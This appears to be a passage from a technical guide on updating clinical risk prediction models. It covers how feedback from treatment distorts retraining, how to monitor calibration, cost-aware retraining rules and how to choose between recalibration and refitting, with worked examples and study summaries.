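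*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when each new model fits the latest data perfectly and replaces the old one. The predictions may settle on one value or swing between two, depending on how strongly treatment responds to the predicted risk. In the example, they swing because treatment changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose instead that the share of patients treated is always twice the predicted risk, so 80% receive treatment at a prediction of 40% and 48% at a prediction of 24%. The original model predicts 40%, and successive refits predict 24%, 30% and 28% before settling at 28.6%. The model is now calibrated, but 28.6% of patients have the outcome, compared with 24% under the original model, which appeared to overpredict badly.

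Feedback can also distort a single coefficient. Liley and colleagues imagine a score for emergency admissions that correctly identifies a drug as a risk factor. Doctors respond by taking patients off the drug. The patients' records, made before the doctors acted, still list the drug, but the admissions it would have caused no longer happen. A refitted score therefore underestimates the drug's danger. Refitting avoids this problem if nobody acts on the score, for example when surgeons use EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their risk.

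### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

In October 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues published a simulation of this feedback in intensive care. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

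HealthDay (2023) reports that when the simulated hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. When the hospital used a kidney injury model before developing a mortality model, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity at the same sensitivity. When it used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, for example, false alarms would double from 200 to 400 per 1,000 patients without the outcome.

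The losses in the mortality model that followed the kidney injury model show that one team's model can cause this problem in another team's model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. A new mortality model is then trained on data that include patients who were severely ill on admission but survived, without any information about why they survived.

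A simulation like this can show that a standard update may do harm even if the treatment works and the patient population stays the same, but not how large the harm is in a real hospital. The admissions were real, but the researchers had to assume how staff would respond to predictions and which outcomes treatment would prevent. The results also don't show how much of an existing model's decline comes from feedback rather than ordinary drift. Lost specificity isn't always a sign of harm either, because a patient whose death the model helped to prevent is recorded as a false alarm. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports Vaid and colleagues' reasonable advice that developers simulate the planned updates at each site before using a model there.

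### Monitoring patients who received standard care

In the worked example, the model predicts what happens without the extra treatment, so the 200 untreated patients provide the most direct check. If 80 of them have the outcome, the prediction of 40% was right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) bases a monitoring method on such patients and calls the problem confounding medical interventions. Its motivating example is TREWS, a warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. TREWS alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner.

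Patients who receive only standard care tend to have low predicted risks, so the model's AUC or error rate in this group would differ from its value in all patients, and would change whenever doctors treated more or fewer people. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration, checking whether patients on standard care with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as before. One could instead reweight these patients to resemble all patients, but that requires knowing each patient's chance of treatment, which changes as doctors come to trust or distrust the model.

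The method needs one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Under the second, time-constant selection bias, doctors may use information missing from the data, such as how ill a patient looks. Untreated patients may then have a lower risk than other patients with the same prediction, as long as the difference stays the same over time. The monitor can also adjust for other recorded factors that affect treatment, and the assumption then has to hold only among patients who share those factors too.

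The control chart is a form of CUSUM that estimates each untreated patient's expected risk from earlier patients and tests for a change at every possible date. Because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing, the software keeps recalculating the alarm limit. It simulates the same patients' outcomes many times, assuming nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulations would have raised an alarm by that point. A team that also updates the model must use separate patients for updating and monitoring.

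Feng and colleagues applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients. They counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year, with the false-alarm probability set at 20%. The hospital had not used the model in care, so the example does not test the chart on outcomes that the model had influenced.

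### Do the assumptions hold in ordinary practice?

Conditional exchangeability is hard to believe on a hospital ward. Doctors decide whom to treat partly on information missing from the record, including how a patient looks and what the family has told them. Suppose the 200 untreated patients are the ones who look best, and only 25% of them have the outcome. The model's 40% is still right for the whole group of 1,000, but a chart that uses 40% as the expected rate among the untreated will raise a false alarm.

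If the gap is constant, analysts can estimate the 25% from an initial period and use it as the chart's baseline. A later fall to 20% would correctly indicate that risk has fallen by five percentage points. But many ordinary events can change the gap. A new blood test might help doctors pick out low-risk patients, which would lower the rate among the untreated to 15% without any change in overall risk. If doctors instead come to trust the model more and rely less on their own judgement, the patients they leave untreated will be more typical, and the rising rate in that group could hide a real fall in risk.

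In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, doctors began to give more weight to an unrecorded factor at the same moment that patients' risk changed, and the chart's power to detect the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model's performance worsened. But one event can change both treatment and risk. In the nausea example, the anaesthesia department changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs during the pandemic, when the types of patients having surgery and their general health were also changing.

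The method also needs enough untreated patients at the risk levels where change occurs. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, the method took much longer to detect the change than it did when doctors ignored the predictions. The method also divides patients into treated and untreated, but treatment is less clear-cut in practice. An alert that leads a doctor to start antibiotics two hours earlier changes the patient's care, but the record would show antibiotics either way.

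### Predictions that bring about the outcome

A prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely, as when staff withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis because it is scarce or seems futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model uses tumour growth and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

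Monitoring the AUC would miss the harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

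A calibration check would find that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours had fallen from 40% to 20%. An ordinary update would then lower the model's prediction for them to 20%, which would seem to confirm that treating them was futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient dies without it. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. If the technology improved in the meantime, nobody would find out that it could now save them.

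A prediction can make it harder to learn from an outcome even when it doesn't change that outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the patient would have had the predicted outcome anyway, but the prediction affected how it came about. For instance, if doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis, and the patient would have died in any case, they cannot tell from the death whether the prognosis was right.

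Whether a change in AUC is good or bad depends on whom the hospital treated before it used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple case with one yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. If nobody used to receive a preventive treatment and the hospital starts giving it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means that the model is helping. If everybody used to receive it and the hospital now restricts it to high-risk patients, the same fall means that the model is doing harm.

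They also prove that if such a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment had no effect. So good calibration after launch is no evidence that a model is improving treatment. But the proof assumes that nothing else has changed. In a real hospital, a rise in patients' underlying risk could cancel out the effect of successful treatment and leave a useful model looking calibrated.

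### Remedies and their costs

**Recording what staff saw and did.** *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the prediction entered the doctor's decision, what treatment the doctor then intended, and what treatment the patient received. Treatment records alone cannot separate these steps. A doctor may treat a high-risk patient without looking at the prediction, or may follow the prediction but have the patient refuse the treatment. Even if a log shows that the prediction appeared on screen, staff may not have used it.

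The log should have an entry for each patient, because an average can hide important differences. Yang and colleagues describe two equally sized groups of patients for whom the model recommends treatment. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other. If doctors follow 90% of recommendations in the first group and 50% in the second, the overall rate of bad outcomes is four points lower than if the percentages were reversed, although doctors follow 70% of recommendations overall in both cases. Logging requires software work and some staff time, and it does not by itself show what patients' risk would have been without treatment. But the other remedies depend on it, and hospitals cannot easily reconstruct the information later.

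**Modelling the risk without treatment.** The maintainer can include treatment in the model and predict each patient's risk with treatment set to "none". In the worked example, the risk in the data is 20% with treatment and 40% without it, so the updated model still predicts 40% and treatment continues. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. It works with routine care data only if they include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. If the untreated patients were healthier, with a risk of 25%, the model would predict 25% for everyone and treatment would wrongly stop. Trial data avoid this problem but are expensive and often unavailable. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) argues for modelling the disease, treatment decisions and the timing of measurements together, since each affects the others. That may be more realistic for patients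 whose treatment changes from day to day, but it requires more data and more assumptions.

**Withholding predictions from a random group.** Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set of patients for whom the hospital calculates no prediction. Random selection makes these patients comparable with everyone else, even on factors that doctors know about but the record omits. However, they lose any benefit of the model. If doctors in the worked example treat nobody without a prediction, the hospital can use a hold-out group of 100 patients to estimate the 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points, but the group has 16 extra outcomes. With 400 patients, the margin is about five points, but there are 64 extra outcomes. In practice, doctors would treat some of these patients on their own judgement, which would reduce the harm. The group would then show the risk under usual care without the model,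 which is lower than the risk with no treatment.

A hospital can instead randomise whole wards or teams, so that doctors do not apply what they learn from one patient's prediction to patients in the hold-out group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use, because it compares patients' outcomes directly. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that it can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Repeating the trial for every update would rarely be practical, but a hospital can keep a small hold-out group between trials if an ethics committee accepts it.

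Data from patients treated before the model was introduced are worth keeping because the model did not influence their outcomes. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study of feedback that used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. In that study, repeated updates could increase false positives even when the AUC looked stable, and retraining on the full history was more robust than updating incrementally on recent data alone.

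Including earlier data in a refit may only delay the problem. If the worked example has 1,000 patients from before the model and 1,000 from after it, a refit on all of them predicts 32% and treatment continues. After another 1,000 patients are treated in the same way, the prediction falls to 29.3% and treatment stops. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would slow this fall but leave less data to learn from. Earlier patients may also be a poor guide to current ones for reasons unrelated to the model, such as other changes in care. Liley and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell from past and present outcomes alone whether a model has become inaccurate through drift or because people acted on it.

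## Deciding whether the change justifies an update

Even when monitoring has raised an alarm and the maintainer has ruled out the model's own influence on outcomes as the explanation, correcting the predictions may not change anyone's care. In the invented kidney model, a pharmacist reviews every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or above. If the intercept is 0.1 too high on the log-odds scale, correcting it removes the review only for patients with predictions between 10% and 10.9%. If it is 0.7 too high, as it was after better care halved the odds of injury, correcting it removes the review for everyone between 10% and 18%. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would probably detect either error within the year, although correcting the smaller one would change care for fewer patients.

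Whether an update is justified also depends on how staff use the predictions. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, followed a fixed score through five surveys of American school students. They point out that an intercept error of 0.1 could change who is referred if a service refers everyone above a risk threshold. If the service has a fixed number of places and gives them to the highest scorers, recalibration doesn't change who gets one, because the ranking stays the same. But when doctors tell patients their risk, or managers compare hospitals' results with predicted results, an error matters at every level of risk.

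### Finding the cause

Recalibration is quick and makes the predicted number of events match the observed number, whatever caused the mismatch. *Against reflexive recalibration*, a 2025 paper, criticises teams that adjust a model without considering why it was miscalibrated. One example is the Framingham model of heart disease, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factor values and incidence with each group's own figures but did not discuss the reason for the error. Another team did the same for Indigenous Australians, whose risk the model underestimated.

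A data fault is better repaired at its source than corrected by updating the model. Suppose the hospital's record system stops sending diagnoses, so the kidney model treats every patient as non-diabetic. The 80-year-old diabetic woman's predicted risk falls from 19% to 10%, and the hospital sees more injuries than the model predicts. Raising the intercept would correct the predicted total, but diabetic patients' risks would still be too low and everyone else's would be too high. Once the hospital restored the missing field, the recalibrated model would overpredict for everyone.

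If the data are sound, the maintainer can compare observed with expected events in groups of patients. Suppose the model expects 60 kidney injuries among diabetic patients and 60 among the rest. Counts of 46 and 47 suggest that the outcome has become less common in general, so the maintainer should recalibrate the model. Counts of 33 and 61 suggest that the relation between diabetes and injury has changed, so the diabetes coefficient needs revising. Before making either change, the maintainer should check how staff record the outcome. Doctors find kidney injury by testing creatinine, so a hospital that tests less often will record fewer injuries among equally ill patients.

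Several causes can act at once and partly cancel out, so a small change in the overall rate can hide larger ones. Ma and colleagues split each change in the frequency of suicide attempts into a part due to students giving different answers and a part due to a different risk for the same answers. The two parts had opposite signs in three of the four later surveys.

Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the model because it is no longer needed. If the hospital hires enough pharmacists to review every admission, it doesn't need the kidney prediction to choose which patients to review. Withdrawal is also right if even the best available update does no better than reviewing everyone or no one.

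Patients may be at risk while staff investigate. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI in pathology, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, so that staff can suspend a dangerous system while they look for the cause. It treats retraining as one option after that investigation, not as the automatic response to every shift.

### What an update is worth

Net benefit, introduced earlier, puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. Suppose the maintainer runs the current kidney model and an updated version on the same recent patients. Per 1,000 patients at the 10% threshold, the current model has 60 true positives and 200 false positives, and the updated one has 58 and 150. Each false positive counts for 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, of a true positive:

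current model: 60 − 200/9 = 37.8

updated model: 58 − 150/9 = 41.3

The gain from updating is about 3.6 net true positives per 1,000 patients, equivalent to detecting that many more patients with kidney injury without any extra false alarms. Among 20,000 patients a year, the gain is 71 net true positives.

The update avoids 1,000 needless reviews a year but misses 40 more injuries. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed injury is than a needless review. The 10% threshold implies that it is nine times as bad. Anyone who thinks it is more than 25 times as bad should reject the update, because it misses one more injury for every 25 reviews it avoids. The clinicians responsible for the threshold should therefore see both counts as well as the net figure.

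The gain is also an estimate. In a test on 1,000 patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 6.7 per 1,000, or 8 to 134 a year. The interval would be wider if the update also added some patients to the review list.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which describes a test for accepting updates, reports for each clinical task the number of cases flagged before and after the update, the extra true and false positives per 1,000, and the net benefit. It also compares the model with flagging everyone and flagging no one. In three tasks, including predicting asthma and high blood pressure from national survey data, the model beat both policies only after the update. Such an update has a stronger case than one that slightly improves a model already worth using, because without it the hospital would do at least as well by flagging everyone or no one.

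### Weighing errors against the cost of retraining

Drift detectors do not account for the cost of acting on their alarms. Cost-aware retraining weighs that cost against the errors the old model would keep making.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a method based on a measure called staleness cost. For each new case that needs a prediction, CARA weights the model's errors on recent cases with known outcomes by how closely those cases resemble the new one. It then subtracts the same weighted error calculated on the training data, so that cases that were always hard to predict do not count as drift. If a hospital uses a model only for adults, a change in risk among children would add little to the model's staleness cost.

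The main version of CARA retrains when staleness cost crosses a threshold. Another version retrains when the total staleness cost since the last retraining crosses a threshold, and a third retrains at fixed intervals. CARA uses past data to find the threshold or interval that would have minimized total staleness and retraining costs.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on synthetic data and three real datasets, on electricity prices, flight delays and forest cover. They compared it with the best retraining schedule in hindsight, with never retraining, and with retraining whenever ADWIN or DDM, another drift detector, raised an alarm. The table shows how far each strategy's cost exceeded that of the best schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

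| Strategy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| CARA, threshold version | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Retrain at each ADWIN alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Retrain at each DDM alarm | 157% | 100% | 57% |

On the electricity data, retraining at every ADWIN alarm had a far higher cost than never retraining. However, the costs include CARA's own estimate of staleness, which favours CARA in the comparison. ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three real datasets, with 80% against 66% on forest cover, although the paper's abstract says CARA was more accurate than the detectors. On electricity prices and forest cover, CARA retrained less but made more errors, which is worthwhile only if the stated cost of retraining is right. On flight delays, CARA's threshold version retrained 28 times, against 24 for ADWIN, and was still slightly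 less accurate.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the same trade-off into a simpler formula:

total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

Here e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by e × N. If α is 0.1, one retraining costs as much as getting 10% of a period's predictions wrong.

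The method uses a simple regression to forecast the error rate of any model, including models not yet trained. The predictors are when the model was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two and a summary of how far the data have shifted. The method then estimates total cost pessimistically, at the 95th percentile, with and without retraining now, and chooses the option with the lower estimate.

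Regol and colleagues tested the forecasting method on five real and two synthetic datasets. It had the lowest cost on six, though the margin was negligible on one of these, a set of online reviews. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On electricity prices with α at 0.9, the forecasting method almost never retrained, and the best schedule in hindsight did not retrain at all. With α at 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and the forecasting method only 2.5 times, so it retrained too rarely when the cost of retraining was low. The drift detectors retrained equally often at both values of α.

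The paper also gives a quick test of whether retraining is worth considering. The best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where T is the number of periods ahead and L is the most that training data one period newer can change the error rate. If data one year newer never changes the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points and α is 0.1, then √(α/L) is 10, so the best schedule for the next ten years has no retraining.

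None of these datasets is clinical, and a hospital would have to change several parts of both methods. Both count wrong classifications, a poor measure of error when the outcome is uncommon. If 4% of patients have kidney injury, a model that never predicts it is right 96% of the time. Lost net benefit is a better measure. Both methods also assume that outcomes arrive with each batch of data, whereas a hospital may wait months for them. The only options they include are keeping and retraining the model, although changing one number in it may be enough.

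The models in *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, a 2025 study, could be trained in about a minute on a personal computer. In a hospital, however, the effort of updating a model goes into checking the new version, getting it approved, installing it and explaining it to staff.

Suppose updating the kidney model takes 400 hours, and a pharmacist's review takes 20 minutes. At the 10% threshold, one true positive is worth nine reviews, or three hours, so the update must yield 133 net true positives to justify the time spent on it. At 71 a year, that takes just under two years. If the hospital plans to replace its record system next spring and will have to refit the model then anyway, a full update now is hard to justify. A change to the intercept that achieved the same gain and took only 100 hours would justify the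 time in under six months.

The conversion into hours is crude, and some harms should not be converted. Saving staff time would not justify leaving one group of patients with badly wrong predictions.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

A team can update a model on fixed dates or wait for a trigger, a rule set in advance that starts a review or an update when a monitored measure crosses a limit. A 2022 study compared three updating strategies for a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to help compare the quality of care in its 18 regions. The study covered 90,295 procedures from the six years after the model's development.

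The original model predicted a third more injuries than occurred, with a ratio of observed to expected injuries of 0.75. Retraining it every year, five times in all, raised the ratio to 0.94. The trigger-based strategy, which monitored performance to decide when and how to update, retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, for a ratio of 1.01. It was more accurate with fewer and smaller updates. One likely reason is that a model retrained every year on past patients lags behind when risk keeps falling.

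Updating the model changed which regions needed attention, but updating on a schedule led to the same conclusions as updating in response to a trigger. The original model overpredicted, so most regions looked better than expected. Under either updating strategy, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) compared strategies for updating models that predict death among Veterans Affairs patients. One strategy used a statistical test to choose between keeping, recalibrating and refitting the model. This mostly led to occasional recalibration, and the resulting predictions were better calibrated than those from models that were never updated or models that were refitted every year. Logistic regression, penalized logistic regression, random forest and neural network models needed different updates at different times, so a single update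 schedule would suit some of a hospital's models badly.

Both studies were retrospective, but the same research group has also used its methods in a live trial in catheterisation laboratories, which began just before the Covid-19 pandemic. *Machine learning aids injury prevention in cardiac cath labs* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2023) reports that a team led by Sharon Davis maintained the trial's algorithms through the shifts in data that the pandemic caused. This shows that the approach is workable in practice, but the trial did not compare it with updating on a fixed schedule.

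Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, examined both approaches over ten annual rounds of data from the UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry. Their model predicts five-year survival without a transplant. A proactive pipeline tried several updates every year, however well the current model was doing. It adopted one if it was better on at least one of four performance measures and not meaningfully worse on the others. A reactive pipeline acted only on one of these triggers:

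- a fall of 2% or more in the C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for survival data
- a rise of 0.01 or more in the Brier score
- a calibration intercept more than 0.1 from 0, or a slope more than 0.1 from 1
- a new predictor

The proactive pipeline changed the model in nine of the ten years and the reactive one in six. Between the fourth and seventh years, the reactive pipeline did not change its model and had slightly better calibration than the pipeline that updated every year. More sensitive triggers made calibration worse. However, the two pipelines used different updating methods, so their results do not isolate the effect of timing.

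Tanner and colleagues report that the final proactive model's C-index was 0.08 higher than the initial model's, but the two figures come from different years' patients. Among the final year's patients, the initial model had a C-index of 0.91 and the updated model 0.92. Calibration improved more. In the reactive pipeline, the number of deaths and transplants in the final year was 77% of what the initial model predicted and 91% of what the updated model predicted.

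The second year shows how a trigger can mislead. The original model's C-index fell from 0.87 to 0.82, and the reactive pipeline refitted the model. The refitted model also scored 0.82. A year later, the original model scored 0.88 without any update. The second year's patients were probably harder to rank, or the fall was chance. A trigger based on past performance cannot detect this, so the maintainer should also check whether an updated model would do better on the same patients.

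Fixed schedules work well when outcomes arrive quickly and updating takes little effort. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, from 2026, simulated a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed, an outcome known within hours. Without retraining, its daily error in the number of beds rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the error averaged 2.6, and monthly retraining was not significantly worse. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, another 2026 study of emergency patients, half-yearly retraining raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and quarterly retraining did not improve it further. For such models, having either a schedule or a trigger for updating matters more than which one is used.

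Triggered updates are better suited to sudden disruption. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, a 2025 study that included the pandemic, found that updates triggered by a shift in the data worked better than updates at fixed intervals. Updates triggered by changes in performance also did better in *Temporal Drift in Action*, described earlier. Most hospitals would do well to combine a trigger with a fixed review date, because a trigger can fail unnoticed when outcomes are late or the monitoring breaks.

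### Updating early or waiting

If a hospital updates a model only after finding a fault, some patients will already have received wrong predictions. For a ten-year outcome, the evidence may arrive too late to help them. When a hospital knows that a new treatment or laboratory method is coming, it can prepare an update in advance. Tanner and colleagues warn that a reactive pipeline may respond slowly to a new drug, because few treated patients have outcomes at first and measured performance does not drop. They suggest allowing outside information to trigger an update. The shortage of data also limits early updates, although clinical trial results can partly make up for it. A new predictor can also justify updating a model that has no fault.

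The best evidence for waiting comes from Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023), who used data from four large American health systems to study a model that predicts self-harm in the 90 days after a mental health visit. The team had developed the model on visits from 2009 to mid-2015, when its AUC was 0.851. In about 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019, its AUC stayed between 0.840 and 0.849 and its calibration remained similar, even though the health systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes in those years.

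Simon and colleagues also developed a new model for each year, choosing from 311 possible predictors. These models had AUCs between 0.790 and 0.853, so annual redevelopment brought no consistent advantage, and at least one new model was clearly worse at ranking patients. The selected predictors were much the same each year, except that depression questionnaires appeared more often as clinics recorded them more often. In the antibiotic study, the original, retrained and incrementally updated models also performed similarly in 2023, after a period of fairly stable resistance rates.

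Despite these results, models of self-harm may still need updating. The school survey score of Ma and colleagues kept an AUC of at least 0.852, but it overestimated average risk in three of the four later surveys. Simon and colleagues could conclude that their model was still sound only because they checked it. The argument for waiting therefore supports continued monitoring without automatic updates.

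Needless updates can also do harm. Refitting adds noise, particularly when there are few recent outcomes. When Ma and colleagues refitted their score on 250 students, its AUC fell by about 0.04. Tanner and colleagues note that abrupt changes in predictions are likely to confuse clinicians and patients. A team that updates early should have a specific reason to expect a change, or enough new data to show that the update is better.

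### A decision rule

The maintainer rarely knows for certain that a model is out of date. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) gives a rule for this uncertainty. Retrain when the probability that the model is out of date enough to matter exceeds

cost of a needless update / (cost of a needless update + cost of waiting with an outdated model)

If delaying a needed update would do three times as much harm as making a needless one, the team should update once the probability that an update is needed passes 25%. The threshold rises to 75% if a needless update would be three times as harmful as the delay.

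For the kidney model, a written rule could run as follows. The numbers are examples, and each hospital would set its own.

1. Review the model every year, within two weeks of any alarm, and before any planned change to treatment, laboratory methods or records.
2. Check the data feed and the recording of outcomes first. Repair any fault and repeat the assessment before changing the model. Suspend the model if its predictions could endanger patients in the meantime.
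3. Check whether treatment prompted by the model explains the gap between predictions and outcomes. If it does, do not recalibrate to those outcomes.
4. Compare observed with expected events overall and in the main patient groups. Prepare a recalibration if the error is general, and a revision if it depends on a predictor.
5. Run the current and updated models on the same recent patients, keeping these separate from the patients used to prepare the update. Calculate the gain in net benefit at the 10% threshold, and show clinicians the changes in missed injuries and needless reviews.
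6. Update if the gain per patient × patients per year × years the gain should last exceeds the cost of the update in net true positives, and the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. For the full update described above, a gain of 71 a year comes to 142 over two years, against a cost of 133, so the update goes ahead only if the team expects the gain to last two years.
7. If the gain falls short, keep the model, record the reason and set a date to look again. Do not use this step to leave a patient group with seriously wrong predictions.
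8. Withdraw the model if neither version has a higher net benefit than reviewing everyone and reviewing no one.

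## Choosing between recalibrating, revising and refitting

Once an update is worth making, the maintainer has to decide how much of the model to change. A larger update can fix more kinds of problems, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same recent patients, and the noise in those estimates affects every later prediction.

### Five updates and the faults they repair

In this table, η is the current model's linear predictor, k is its number of predictor coefficients, x is a predictor already in the model and z is a new one. The update estimates α, β, γ, b and c from recent patients' data.

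| Update | New equation for logit p | Numbers estimated | Fault it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | α + η | 1 | Log-odds too high or too low by the same amount for everyone |
| Intercept and slope | α + βη | 2 | Predictions also too extreme, or not extreme enough |
| Selected coefficients | α + βη + γx for each selected predictor | 2 + number selected | A few predictors have gained or lost weight |
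| Full refit | α + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ | k + 1 | Many predictors have changed weight |
| Added predictors | full refit + cz for each new predictor | k + 1 + number added | The model lacks information that now matters |

The first two updates are forms of recalibration. They also work for a random forest or a neural network if η is set to the logit of the model's predicted risk. Fully refitting such a model means retraining it.

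A slope update multiplies every coefficient by the same number. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) applied a model of death after traumatic brain injury to 822 patients from a European survey. Mortality was 34%, compared with 24% in the patients used to develop the model, but the calibration intercept was −0.01 because the predictors already accounted for the patients being sicker. The slope was 1.25, so the predictions were not extreme enough. Multiplying by 1.25 raised the coefficient for each decade of age from 0.28 to 0.35.

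Neither form of recalibration can correct the effect of one predictor alone. In an earlier example, the kidney model predicted 60 injuries among diabetic patients and 60 among the rest, but 33 and 61 occurred. An intercept update would correct the total by predicting about 47 in each group. Adding a term γD, where D indicates diabetes, would correct both groups, but the difference between them is estimated less precisely than an intercept shift. With these counts, the standard error is about 0.22 for the difference and 0.10 for the shift. Estimating the difference as precisely as the shift would take more than four times as many patients.

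A full refit discards what the original data showed about the relative weights of the predictors. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* refitted a model of complications after lung surgery in Chinese patients. In the original model, open surgery raised the log-odds of complications by 0.50 compared with surgery through small incisions. In the refitted model, it lowered them by 0.92, and the coefficient for chronic kidney disease rose from 0.15 to 1.54. The AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703 (confidence interval 0.644 to 0.762). Surgeons in that hospital may have chosen open surgery for different patients, but such large changes in the coefficients with so little gain in AUC look more like noise.

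Adding a predictor is also difficult because the original patients usually have no measurements of the new marker. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst, 2016) compared ways of adding one. Re-estimating every coefficient in the patients whose marker had been measured led to overfitting, so the model fitted noise and its predictions were too extreme. Estimating fewer coefficients reduced the problem. Combining old and new patients and filling in the missing marker values statistically gave the most consistent results, but this requires the original data.

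### Working an intercept update

Suppose a model's mean predicted risk is 10%, but 7.5% of recent patients have the outcome. The approximate shift is the difference between the two log-odds:

ln(0.075 / 0.925) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.512 + 2.197 = −0.315

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.386. Subtracting 0.315 gives −1.701, which converts to a risk of 15.4%.

The fitted shift will differ slightly from −0.315 because patients have different risks and the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 2% and half have 18%, so the mean is still 10%. A shift of −0.315 changes these risks to 1.5% and 13.8%, for a mean of 7.6%. Reaching 7.5% exactly requires a shift of −0.336, which moves the patient at 20% to 15.2%. Software finds this value by fitting a logistic regression in which η has a fixed coefficient of 1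 and only the intercept is free. The fitted intercept makes the predicted and observed totals equal.

For an uncommon outcome, the standard error of the shift is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 75 events it is about 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval around −0.315 runs from about −0.55 to −0.08. The data show that risk has fallen, but the size of the correction is still uncertain, even when the update estimates only one number.

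### The closed testing procedure

Vergouwe and colleagues devised the closed testing procedure to limit two problems that arise when a team tests each update against the current model and adopts any that fits significantly better. Running several tests raises the chance of a false finding, and the largest update will always fit its own data best. The procedure uses likelihood ratio tests, which measure how much more probable the observed outcomes are under one model than under another. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and the threshold for significance rises with the degrees of freedom, here the number of extra parameters in the larger model.

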